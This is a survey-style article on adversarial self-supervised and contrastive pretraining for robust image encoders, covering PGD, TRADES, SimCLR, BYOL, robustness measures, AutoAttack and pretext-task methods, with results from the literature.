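# Adversarial self-supervised and contrastive pretraining for robust representations

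## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and learning without labels

Adversarial self-supervised pretraining trains an image encoder without class labels so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image have little effect on the encoder's output. An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called its features. Developers later add a small classifier on top of the encoder and train the classifier with labels for a specific task. Features that change little under attack make it easier to build a classifier that resists attack. The field grew out of adversarial training and self-supervised learning, and most of its methods combine parts of the two.

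### Small changes that fool a classifier

A network that correctly classifies a photograph of a panda may give a different answer for a second picture that looks the same to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs. It also reported that examples made to fool one network often fool others, including networks trained on different images. The definition has hardly changed since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

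The change is called the adversarial perturbation, written δ, and the perturbation radius ε is the largest size it may have. Most work on images measures size by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. Digital images usually store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and developers commonly divide these numbers by 255 before the network receives them, so one step becomes 1/255. A radius of 8/255, the usual choice for the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs in ten classes, lets every red, green or blue value move by up to 8 steps in either direction, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. The ℓ∞ norm doesn't limit how many values change, so an attacker can shift all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image at once.

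That freedom accounts for much of the damage. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a linear unit, which multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 96*m*, even though each input changes only slightly.

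Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Networks trained on noisy images still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, close to the 89.4% for a network with no special training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%, although the test used the same simple one-step attack as the training.

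### Adversarial training

Supervised adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its label and θ the network's weights. *L* is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

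Finding the exact inner maximum is impractical for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats the following step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the radius. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓ*L* indicates whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the loss. PGD uses only this sign and moves every number by the step size α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit.

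For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, all on the 0–255 scale. Suppose the red value that started at 120 has reached 127 and the gradient is positive. The next step raises it to 129, one past the limit of 128, so the projection sets it to 128. After the seventh step, the trainer updates the weights using the finished adversarial image and its true label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown compared with ordinary training at more than tenfold.

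PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so a stronger attack may exist. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, which the experiments support but do not guarantee. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly (its standard accuracy), compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under attack with seven PGD steps and 45.8% with twenty. Robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attack and the radius are also reported. Later work has largely settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks.

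The loss of standard accuracy led Zhang and colleagues to split the problem in two. Robust error, they showed, is the sum of ordinary error and "boundary error". The latter covers images that the network classifies correctly but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

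The clean term, *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), rewards correct answers on unperturbed images. The smoothness term penalizes any difference between the network's outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy *x*′. The weight 1/λ balances the two terms. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small standard image network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced standard accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

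The label *y* appears only in the clean term, so the smoothness term can also use unlabeled images, as Zhang and colleagues noted. Smoothness alone is not enough, because a network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly smooth but useless. In a two-class toy example from the same paper, a classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary error but is wrong half the time. Training must also keep the outputs for different images apart, and when there are no labels, the self-supervised objective has to do this.

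### Learning features without labels

Self-supervised learning makes a training task out of the images themselves. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, is the method that most adversarial variants start from. It takes a batch of *N* images and produces two views of each, that is, two randomly altered copies, by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The encoder *f* turns each view into features *h*. A projection head *g*, a small network with one hidden layer, then maps *h* to a second vector *z*, and the loss compares these vectors. For two views *i* and *j* of the same image it is

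$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other 2*N* − 1 views in the batch, and the temperature τ controls how heavily the most similar views count.

View *i* is the anchor and view *j* is its positive. The 2(*N* − 1) views of other images are the negatives, so a batch of 4,096 images gives every anchor 8,190 negatives. The loss is the cross-entropy for identifying which of the other views came from the same image as the anchor. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) had earlier named a loss of this form InfoNCE, and that name is still used. Chen and colleagues call their version NT-Xent.

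The task has to be hard enough to teach the network something. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn little about the objects in them. Colour distortion prevents this. When Chen and colleagues raised its strength from one eighth to the full setting, accuracy on ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. Contrastive learning thus depends on much stronger alterations than supervised training does.

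Developers discard the projection head after pretraining and keep only the encoder, because a linear classifier scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the encoder's output *h* than on the head's output *z*. Chen and colleagues suggest that the loss pushes *z* to drop whatever differs between views, such as colour or orientation, which a later task may need. When they also rotated the images, a small network could recover the rotation from *h* 67.6% of the time but from *z* only 25.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. This complicates robustness, because a contrastive loss enforces stability at *z* rather than at *h*, which the eventual classifier uses.

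The largest SimCLR model reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet with linear probing, which trains only a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. This matched a supervised ResNet-50, a standard network with far fewer parameters.

BYOL, from Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, does without negatives. It uses two networks of nearly the same design: an online network with weights θ and a target network with weights ξ. The online network receives one view of an image, the target network receives the other, and an additional module in the online network, the predictor *q*, tries to predict the target's output. The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length one:

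$$\mathcal{L}=2-2\,\mathrm{sim}\big(q(z_\theta),\,z'_\xi\big)$$

Training adjusts only the online network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss. The target network's weights, ξ, are a slow moving average of θ, updated by ξ ← *m*ξ + (1 − *m*)θ, where *m* starts at 0.996 and rises to 1.

BYOL grew out of the observation that a network can learn better features by predicting those of a randomly initialized network. Under linear probing on ImageNet, the random network's features gave 1.4% accuracy, while those of a second network trained to predict them gave 18.8%. BYOL repeats this step continuously, with targets that improve during training, and reached 74.3% with a ResNet-50, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

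Two networks with constant output would have zero BYOL loss, so BYOL could fail in the same way as smoothness alone. Grill and colleagues did not see this collapse in their experiments. They hypothesize that the predictor and the slow average together make the constant solution unstable.

Masked image modeling is another kind of pretraining that matters for robustness. It hides parts of an image and trains a network, typically a vision transformer, to predict them from the rest. Qi and Shah (2022) point out in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* that if the task is too easy, the network can fill the gaps from similar neighbouring patches and learn only low-level features.

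CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned images so that an image and its caption have similar features. It can then classify images zero-shot, without training a classifier, by assigning each image to the class whose text description has the most similar features.

### Why researchers joined the two

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 that fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. They also proved that in a simple model with two bell-shaped clusters of points in *d* dimensions, a single example can be enough to train an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √*d*, whatever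 the training algorithm.

Labeling that much data is expensive, but unlabeled images are plentiful. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed that unlabeled images can supply much of the missing data. Their approach still needed some labels to start. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) asked whether robust training needs class labels at all.

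Contrastive learning seemed a natural candidate because it already trains for invariance. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* that one cause of adversarial fragility is that small changes to the input produce large changes in the features, and a contrastive loss penalizes differences between the features of two views. But SimCLR learns invariance to random alterations, and the MNIST experiments with noise had already suggested that this helps little against a deliberately chosen perturbation. Kim and colleagues confirmed that SimCLR alone remains vulnerable. The remedy is to search for the perturbation that raises the contrastive loss most and train the encoder on the result. This keeps the min-max structure of adversarial training but needs no labels.

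The field has two recurring questions, and the first is whether this matches supervised adversarial training. In 2023 the answer was still mostly no. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, reported 46.2% robust accuracy for supervised training and 37.6% for an established label-free method, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training, without attacks, the corresponding gap was under one point. Their own method reached 46.46%, but only with a final stage of training on pseudo-labels, which are class assignments obtained by clustering the images. The supervised baseline was also the plain PGD recipe from 2017, not the strongest available.

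The other question is where the robustness comes from. A label-free method usually changes several things at once, including the attack, the loss and the strength of the augmentation, and many evaluations then add adversarial training with labels. Jiang and colleagues applied supervised adversarial training to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which reached 49.36% robust accuracy from random weights and 52.82% from their pretrained encoder. Pretraining therefore added about 3.5 percentage points, but this comparison does not isolate which part of the pretraining objective produced the gain.

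## What counts as a robust representation, and how it is measured

Researchers use "robust" to describe two properties of an encoder. The first is stability, which means that the features *f*(*x* + δ) stay close to *f*(*x*) for any permitted perturbation δ. The second is robust accuracy, which means that a simple classifier trained on the features still classifies images correctly when an attacker perturbs them.

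A constant encoder, which gives every image the same features, is perfectly stable but useless. A classifier on top of it gets 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with or without an attack.

Features can also move a long way without harming accuracy, if they move in a direction that the classifier ignores. Suppose a linear classifier gives class *a* the score *w*ₐ·*h* + *b*ₐ, where *h* is the feature vector, and picks the class with the highest score. The distance from *h* to the boundary between the chosen class *a* and another class *b* is

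$$m_{ab}(h)=\frac{(w_a-w_b)\cdot h+b_a-b_b}{\|w_a-w_b\|}$$

An attack that moves the features by less than the smallest of these distances can't change the prediction. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on how far the features move relative to the distance between classes.

Stability can be measured without labels or a particular task, which is useful because people who publish an encoder often don't know what others will build on it.

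### Measuring stability without labels

Raw distances are hard to compare, because one encoder may simply produce larger numbers than another. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, compare the shift that an attack causes with the distances between different images. Their attack is PGD with the classification loss replaced by *d*(*f*(*x̂*), *f*(*x*)), the distance between the features of the perturbed image *x̂* and those of the original. Their "universal quantile" is the share of random image pairs whose features are no farther apart than that:

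$$q=\mathbb{P}_{x',x''}\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\le d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))\big]$$

A quantile of 99.9% means that the attack moved the features at least as far as the distance between almost any two unrelated images.

Other measures depend on an image's neighbours. Breakaway risk is the probability that the perturbed image is closer to a random other image than to its original. Nearest-neighbour accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of perturbed images whose closest clean image in the whole dataset is still the original. For overlap risk, the attacker perturbs two images, *x* and *x*′, so that each resembles the other. An overlap occurs if the perturbed copy of *x*′ is closer to *x* than the perturbed copy of *x* is.

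The constant encoder gets perfect scores on all three of these neighbour measures because every distance is zero, so no image is ever strictly closer than another. Only the universal quantile shows the problem. It is 100%, the worst possible value, because it counts pairs where one distance is no greater than the other, and this holds for every pair when all distances are zero.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested six self-supervised encoders and a supervised one, all based on ResNet-50. With 50 attack steps and a radius of 0.05, or about 13/255, the median quantile was 99.9% for all seven. Under weaker attacks, the encoders' results differed, but their ranking depended on the measure. AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk, at 34%, but also the highest breakaway risk, more than ten times that of a later version of SimCLR.

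They also fine-tuned MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder, on adversarial images without labels. When the images were made by attacking the contrastive loss, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 0% to 64% and overlap risk fell from 92% to 0%. The benefit to a classifier was much smaller. In one test, the attacker perturbed pictures of cats and dogs so that the features of one animal resembled those of the other, without access to the linear classifier. Fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate from 34% to 15% with three attack steps, but only from 76% to 72% with 50 steps, although the successful images had distortions that a person could notice. These results support the paper's recommendation to report label-free measures together with the accuracy of a linear classifier.

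### Three protocols with a classifier

Most papers report robust accuracy instead, and they use three protocols to obtain it.

Standard linear probing freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on clean images. The attacker then perturbs the test images, using gradients through the classifier and encoder together. In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) prefer this protocol because it leaves the pretrained encoder unchanged. But it can understate the robustness achievable with that encoder, because training only on clean images doesn't discourage the classifier from relying on features that an attacker can easily change.

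Measured robustness also depends on the choice of classifier. Addepalli and colleagues tested an encoder trained with DeACL, an earlier teacher-based method, on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Replacing the linear classifier with a two-layer network raised standard accuracy from 52.9% to 55.1% but lowered robust accuracy from 24.7% to 22.0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 31.3% robust accuracy, but against a weaker attack, because the attack targeted a linear classifier.

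Adversarial linear probing also freezes the encoder but trains the linear classifier on perturbed images. The classifier can then give less weight to fragile features, so the labels used at this stage may account for part of the score. However, they can't compensate for an encoder that lacks robust features. Addepalli and colleagues adversarially trained a linear layer on top of a large WideResNet-34-10 that had been trained normally on CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy remained at 0%.

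Adversarial full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained encoder and adversarially trains the whole network with labels. It suits a developer who wants the most robust final classifier, but it is a weaker measure of pretraining. The labels reshape the encoder, and the result also depends on the number of epochs, the learning rate and the balance between standard and robust accuracy. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, most of the final robust accuracy did not require pretraining.

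Fine-tuning can erase a large difference in robustness between encoders. Addepalli and colleagues pretrained encoders on CIFAR-100 and tested them on STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset. With standard linear probing, robust accuracy was 19.5% for ProFeAT and 11.3% for an encoder from supervised adversarial training. After 25 epochs of adversarial full fine-tuning, the figures were 31.2% and 31.0%. The two tests used different attacks, AutoAttack and a faster substitute called GAMA, but both encoders faced the same attack in each test.

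Many developers instead adapt a robust encoder by fine-tuning the whole network on clean images. In the same set of checks, Addepalli and colleagues found that this reduced an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy to 0%. A good robustness score for a frozen encoder therefore doesn't carry over once a developer retrains the encoder this way.

### AutoAttack and gradient masking

All three protocols depend on the strength of the attack. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can fail when the gradient does not reliably indicate where the loss is high. A network with such gradients may withstand PGD even though adversarial examples exist within the radius. Researchers call this gradient masking.

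AutoAttack guards against misleading gradients by combining four attacks and counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One tries to cause any misclassification, and the other targets specific wrong classes. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it doesn't need gradients and isn't affected when they are misleading.

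The difference between robust accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack was large for RoCL, Kim and colleagues' method, which perturbs images to raise the contrastive loss. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with standard linear probing and a radius of 8/255, Addepalli and colleagues list 39.5% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD but 23.4% under AutoAttack. For an encoder trained with TRADES, the supervised method from the previous section, the figures are 49.4% and 47.6%. Some drop is normal because AutoAttack is stronger, but RoCL's 16-point drop suggests that PGD missed many adversarial examples.

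Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, reported higher figures than 23.4% for RoCL on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, with 40.8% under AutoAttack and 43.6% under PGD. Differences in the network or training may explain this, but the two sets of results imply very different amounts of gradient masking.

A weak attack can also rank methods in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, the label-free method DeACL scored 57.1% under 20-step PGD, ahead of the supervised method TRADES at 54.3%. Under the stronger AutoAttack, DeACL scored 48.9%, behind TRADES at 51.6%.

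### Are ordinary self-supervised encoders robust?

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, concluded that on ImageNet, self-supervised pretraining generally produces more robust features than supervised training, even without adversarial images. They downloaded ResNet-50 encoders from seven self-supervised methods and compared them with one supervised ResNet-50. Of the 34 attacks they used, 18 computed a separate perturbation for each image and 16 were "universal", meaning that a single perturbation had to work on the whole dataset.

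Averaged over all the attacks, the self-supervised encoders scored between 32.1% and 40.5%, and the supervised network scored 34.5%. Four of the seven did better than the supervised network, while DINO, SimCLR and SwAV did slightly worse. The averages hide very large differences between attacks, as four of the encoders show:

| Encoder | Clean images | All 34 attacks | 18 per-image attacks | 16 universal attacks | One-pixel attack | 40-step PGD |
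|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 72.6% | 0.8% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 32.9% | 45.8% | 72.5% | 0.5% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 31.4% | 38.0% | 73.3% | 0.3% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 38.3% | 66.5% | 0.2% |

An attack that changes a single pixel barely affects any of these encoders, yet it counts as much towards the average as PGD, which defeats all of them. The PGD results use a radius of 1, evidently on the 0–255 scale, which is one eighth of the radius usually allowed on CIFAR-10. BYOL scored 0.02% under Carlini–Wagner, another strong attack, and 0% under EADEN. Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works, with no fixed limit on its size, so very low scores are less surprising. The supervised network did as badly as BYOL under both.

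Most of the self-supervised advantage comes from the universal attacks, under which BYOL led the supervised network by almost 8 points, compared with only 1.5 points under per-image attacks. Resistance to universal perturbations may matter to someone who expects that kind of attacker. But robust accuracy usually means accuracy under the worst perturbation of each image, and by that standard none of these encoders is robust.

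Three years earlier, Gupta and colleagues had argued the opposite, that contrastive learning makes encoders more fragile than supervised training does. They attributed this to false negatives, which are negatives from the same class as the anchor. SimCLR treats every other image as a negative, so about one negative in ten is false in CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes. When the anchor is a dog, the loss also pushes its features away from those of other dogs.

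The argument has three steps. First, contrastive training pushes the features of different images apart, so they spread roughly evenly over a sphere. Second, this even spread leaves classes wide and close together, whereas supervised training can pack each class into a tight cluster. Third, images then lie nearer to the boundaries between classes, so a smaller perturbation can push them across. An earlier mathematical analysis by Wang and Isola supports the first step for very large batches, but the other two are closer to intuition than proof.

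Gupta and colleagues tested the idea by comparing supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, with very similar training. The supervised network used a contrastive loss in which images of the same class do not repel each other. Its average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class, compared with 1.19 times for the self-supervised network. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 1/255, the supervised network had 24.3% accuracy and the self-supervised network had 13.7%. When they dropped negatives whose features were too similar to the anchor's, the self-supervised network's accuracy rose to 19.3%, closing about half of the gap. This is the best evidence for their explanation because they changed the suspected cause directly and robustness improved.

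The pattern partly held on ImageNet. BYOL, which uses no negatives, scored 17.3% under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, compared with 16.2% for a supervised ResNet-50 and 4.4% for SimCLR. But Çağatan and colleagues found exceptions when they tested more encoders. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, had the best average of their ResNet-50 encoders, and DINO, which uses no negatives, was among the weakest under per-image attacks. The distances between and within classes did not explain the differences in robustness either.

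The two papers differ more in their interpretations than in their measurements. For the one-step attack that both used, they report nearly the same ImageNet figures for SimCLR, BYOL and the supervised network. The matched CIFAR-10 experiment indicates that false negatives probably do some harm, but they can't be the main reason one published encoder is more robust than another. Those encoders also differ in augmentation, batch size and design. Çağatan and colleagues could compare augmentations and batch sizes only for BYOL. These made little difference under per-image attacks, with every version losing between 56% and 60% of its clean accuracy.

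The dispute concerns only very small perturbations. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues measured 0.0% accuracy under attack for both supervised and self-supervised networks without adversarial training. Removing false negatives from RoCL, which does train on adversarial images, raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.8% to 43.1%. Training on adversarial images therefore accounted for nearly all of the robustness.

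### Attacks that need no downstream task

Larger and newer encoders have the same weakness. DINOv2 is a widely used vision transformer that Meta pretrained on about 142 million images without labels. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) froze a small version and trained a classifier and a segmentation model on its features. Ordinary image damage reduced accuracy only slightly, from 96.3% on clean images to 95.8% after heavy JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) also found contrastive encoders fairly resistant to image corruptions, but treated adversarial robustness separately.

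Attacks on the features alone reduced DINOv2's classification accuracy to between 0.1% and 7.9%, depending on which of the encoder's outputs they targeted. The attacker needed access only to the encoder, not to labels or the classifier. The same perturbed images also ruined segmentation, whereas an attack designed for segmentation left classification accuracy at 40.6%. An unstable encoder can therefore damage several applications at once.

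In one of these experiments, Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the original public DINOv2 encoder and tested them after full fine-tuning on clean images. The fine-tuned network classified 92.4% of the perturbed images correctly. This shows that old perturbations stop working once the weights have changed enough, but not how well the new network would resist an attacker who has its weights.

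Such attacks can also aim for a particular wrong label. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, perturbed images so that their features resembled those of an image the attacker had picked. A classifier unknown to the attacker would then tend to give the perturbed images the same label as the picked image. They tested ten small encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, nine of them self-supervised. In most combinations of encoder and dataset, more than 95% of the perturbed images received the intended label.

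Defending an encoder after its release can reduce its accuracy on clean images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier defence that adversarially fine-tunes the encoder for each task. This defence raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.0% to 68.7%.

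## Self-supervised tasks added to adversarial training

The first attempts to combine self-supervision with adversarial training used pretext tasks rather than a contrastive loss. The answer to a pretext task comes from the image itself, so the task needs no human labels. In rotation prediction, the network predicts whether an image has been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. In a jigsaw task, the network identifies which of several fixed orderings was used to shuffle an image's patches. In Selfie, some patches are hidden, and the network picks which of several candidates belongs in a given gap.

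Researchers have used these tasks in two ways. Some add the pretext loss to supervised adversarial training, so that one network learns from the labels and the pretext task at the same time. Others pretrain the network on the pretext task alone, without labels, and then start adversarial training from the resulting weights.

### Rotation prediction as an extra loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, gave a classifier a second output, which predicts the rotation from the same features that the classifier uses. Their training loss is

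$$\mathcal{L}=L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(y,\,p(x+\delta)\big)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(r,\,p_{\mathrm{rot}}(R_r(x+\delta))\big)$$

where *L*_CE is cross-entropy, *R*ᵣ turns the image by the angle *r*, and the sum runs over the four angles. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second needs no class label, and its weight λ was 0.5.

During training, PGD also attacks the rotation task by looking for a perturbation δ that increases the sum of the classification and rotation losses. The trainer then makes four rotated copies of the perturbed image, and the rotation output predicts how each was rotated. At test time, the attacker increases only the classification loss, because the goal is to fool the classifier.

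On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the extra loss raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.8% to 50.4%, while standard accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. Robust accuracy was the same with 100 steps, and an attack that doesn't use gradients was no more effective. These results make gradient masking less likely, although the evaluation could not include AutoAttack, which did not yet exist.

The gain was much smaller with a stronger baseline, as adding rotation prediction to TRADES improved robust accuracy by only 1.2 points. TRADES alone was about 6.6 points ahead of plain PGD training, so changing the supervised loss helped more than adding the pretext task.

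Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rotation prediction makes a network attend to shape. Stripes may be enough to recognize a zebra, but they don't show whether it is upside down. In a test on images with ordinary damage such as fog and blur, adding rotated training images alone lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.7%, while also training the network to predict the rotation raised it to 76.9%. The test involved no attacks, and the shape explanation remains a conjecture. The NeurIPS 2019 reviewers' main concern was the paper's lack of theoretical justification.

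### Pretext tasks as pretraining

In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020; not the SimCLR team) moved the pretext task into a separate pretraining stage. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images to increase the loss on a rotation, jigsaw or Selfie task, and trained the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 on the perturbed images. They then added untrained final blocks and trained the network with labels.

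Selfie was the best single pretraining task. After adversarial full fine-tuning, the network reached 51.05% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and 86.02% standard accuracy. Adversarial training from random weights gave 47.22% and 84.72%, so pretraining added 3.83 points of robust accuracy and 1.3 points of standard accuracy. Fine-tuning also reached its best result in about half as many epochs, not counting the pretraining.

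These gains do not show that *adversarial* pretraining is useful, because Chen, Liu and colleagues also pretrained on clean images and on images with random noise. The following table gives robust accuracy after the same adversarial full fine-tuning, which reaches 47.2% without pretraining.

| Images used in pretraining | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.4% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
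| Random noise | 50.2% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Adversarial | 51.1% | 50.4% | 49.6% |

Clean pretraining provided nearly all of the benefit. Attacking the images during pretraining helped Selfie by 0.6 points and made rotation and jigsaw slightly worse. Differences this small may well be noise, since the paper lists the adversarial jigsaw result as 49.6% in one table and 48.8% in another. Pretraining apparently gave adversarial training a better starting point, and the labelled stage then supplied most of the robustness.

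Chen, Liu and colleagues also combined the three tasks. They had noticed that networks with different pretraining fail on partly different images. When they made adversarial examples for the Selfie network and tried them on the other two, each of the other networks misclassified about 39%, but not always the same ones. Their combined method, AP-DPE (adversarial pretraining with a diversity-promoting ensemble), trains one shared encoder on all three tasks, with a separate perturbation δᵢ for each. The attack maximizes

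$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\ell_i(\theta,\,x+\delta_i)+\lambda\,g,\qquad g=\log\det(G^{\top}G)$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss for task *i*. Each column of *G* is the gradient of one task's loss with respect to the image, scaled to length one. The term *g* measures how different the directions of these gradients are. With two tasks whose gradients have cosine similarity *c*, it equals log(1 − *c*²), which is 0 when the gradients are perpendicular and about −1.7 when *c* = 0.9. Adding *g* therefore favours perturbations at which the tasks pull in different directions, and the encoder has to withstand this more varied set of attacks.

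Compared with training from random weights, AP-DPE followed by adversarial full fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by 5 points to 52.2% and lowered standard accuracy by 1.7 points to 83.0%. Without the diversity term, the same three tasks gave 49.5% robust accuracy, worse than Selfie alone, so combining tasks did not help by itself. The paper's highest figure, 54.6%, came from averaging the predictions of three separately fine-tuned networks, so it does not measure the robustness of a single encoder.

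### Which loss the attack targets

Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, separated choices that the earlier papers had combined. They added rotation prediction to the adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared three versions. The first used clean rotated images. The second perturbed them with an attack that raised only the classification loss, and the third used an attack that raised both the classification and rotation losses. All three were trained at a radius of 8/255, and the classifier was tested with 20-step PGD.

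| Rotated images | Loss under attack in training | Clean | 3/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Classification | 85.5% | 72.1% | 44.7% | 34.6% |
| Clean | Classification | 86.6% | 73.7% | 44.5% | 33.9% |
| Perturbed | Classification | 86.2% | 74.1% | 45.8% | 35.5% |
| Perturbed | Both | 84.6% | 73.3% | 48.1% | 38.8% |

With clean rotated images, the extra loss improved accuracy on unperturbed images and under weak attacks, but not at the training radius or beyond. The harm was clearer in a second set of experiments with the ℓ2 norm, which measures the overall size of a change rather than the largest change to any one value. For networks trained at a radius of 0.5, the extra loss lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 62.2% at that radius and from 34.1% to 28.8% at twice that radius.

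Raising the weight of the rotation loss strengthened this pattern, with higher standard accuracy and larger losses beyond the training radius. This is probably because clean rotated images contribute a non-robust objective, so giving them more weight shifts training towards clean accuracy and away from resistance to attack.

Only the version with both losses under attack clearly improved robustness at 8/255, by 3.4 points. Kucer and colleagues interpret this as a form of ensemble adversarial training, in which the network learns to withstand attacks on several objectives. Rotation is not essential to the effect, since they obtained 47.6% with a jigsaw task and 48.1% with rotation. The shape explanation is still possible, because solving a jigsaw also requires the network to learn how the parts of an object fit together.

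How the rotated images are used also matters. When Kucer and colleagues trained both classification and rotation prediction on rotated images alone, robust accuracy fell to 36.6% and standard accuracy to 74.9%. The successful versions kept the upright images for classification and added the rotated ones as an extra batch.

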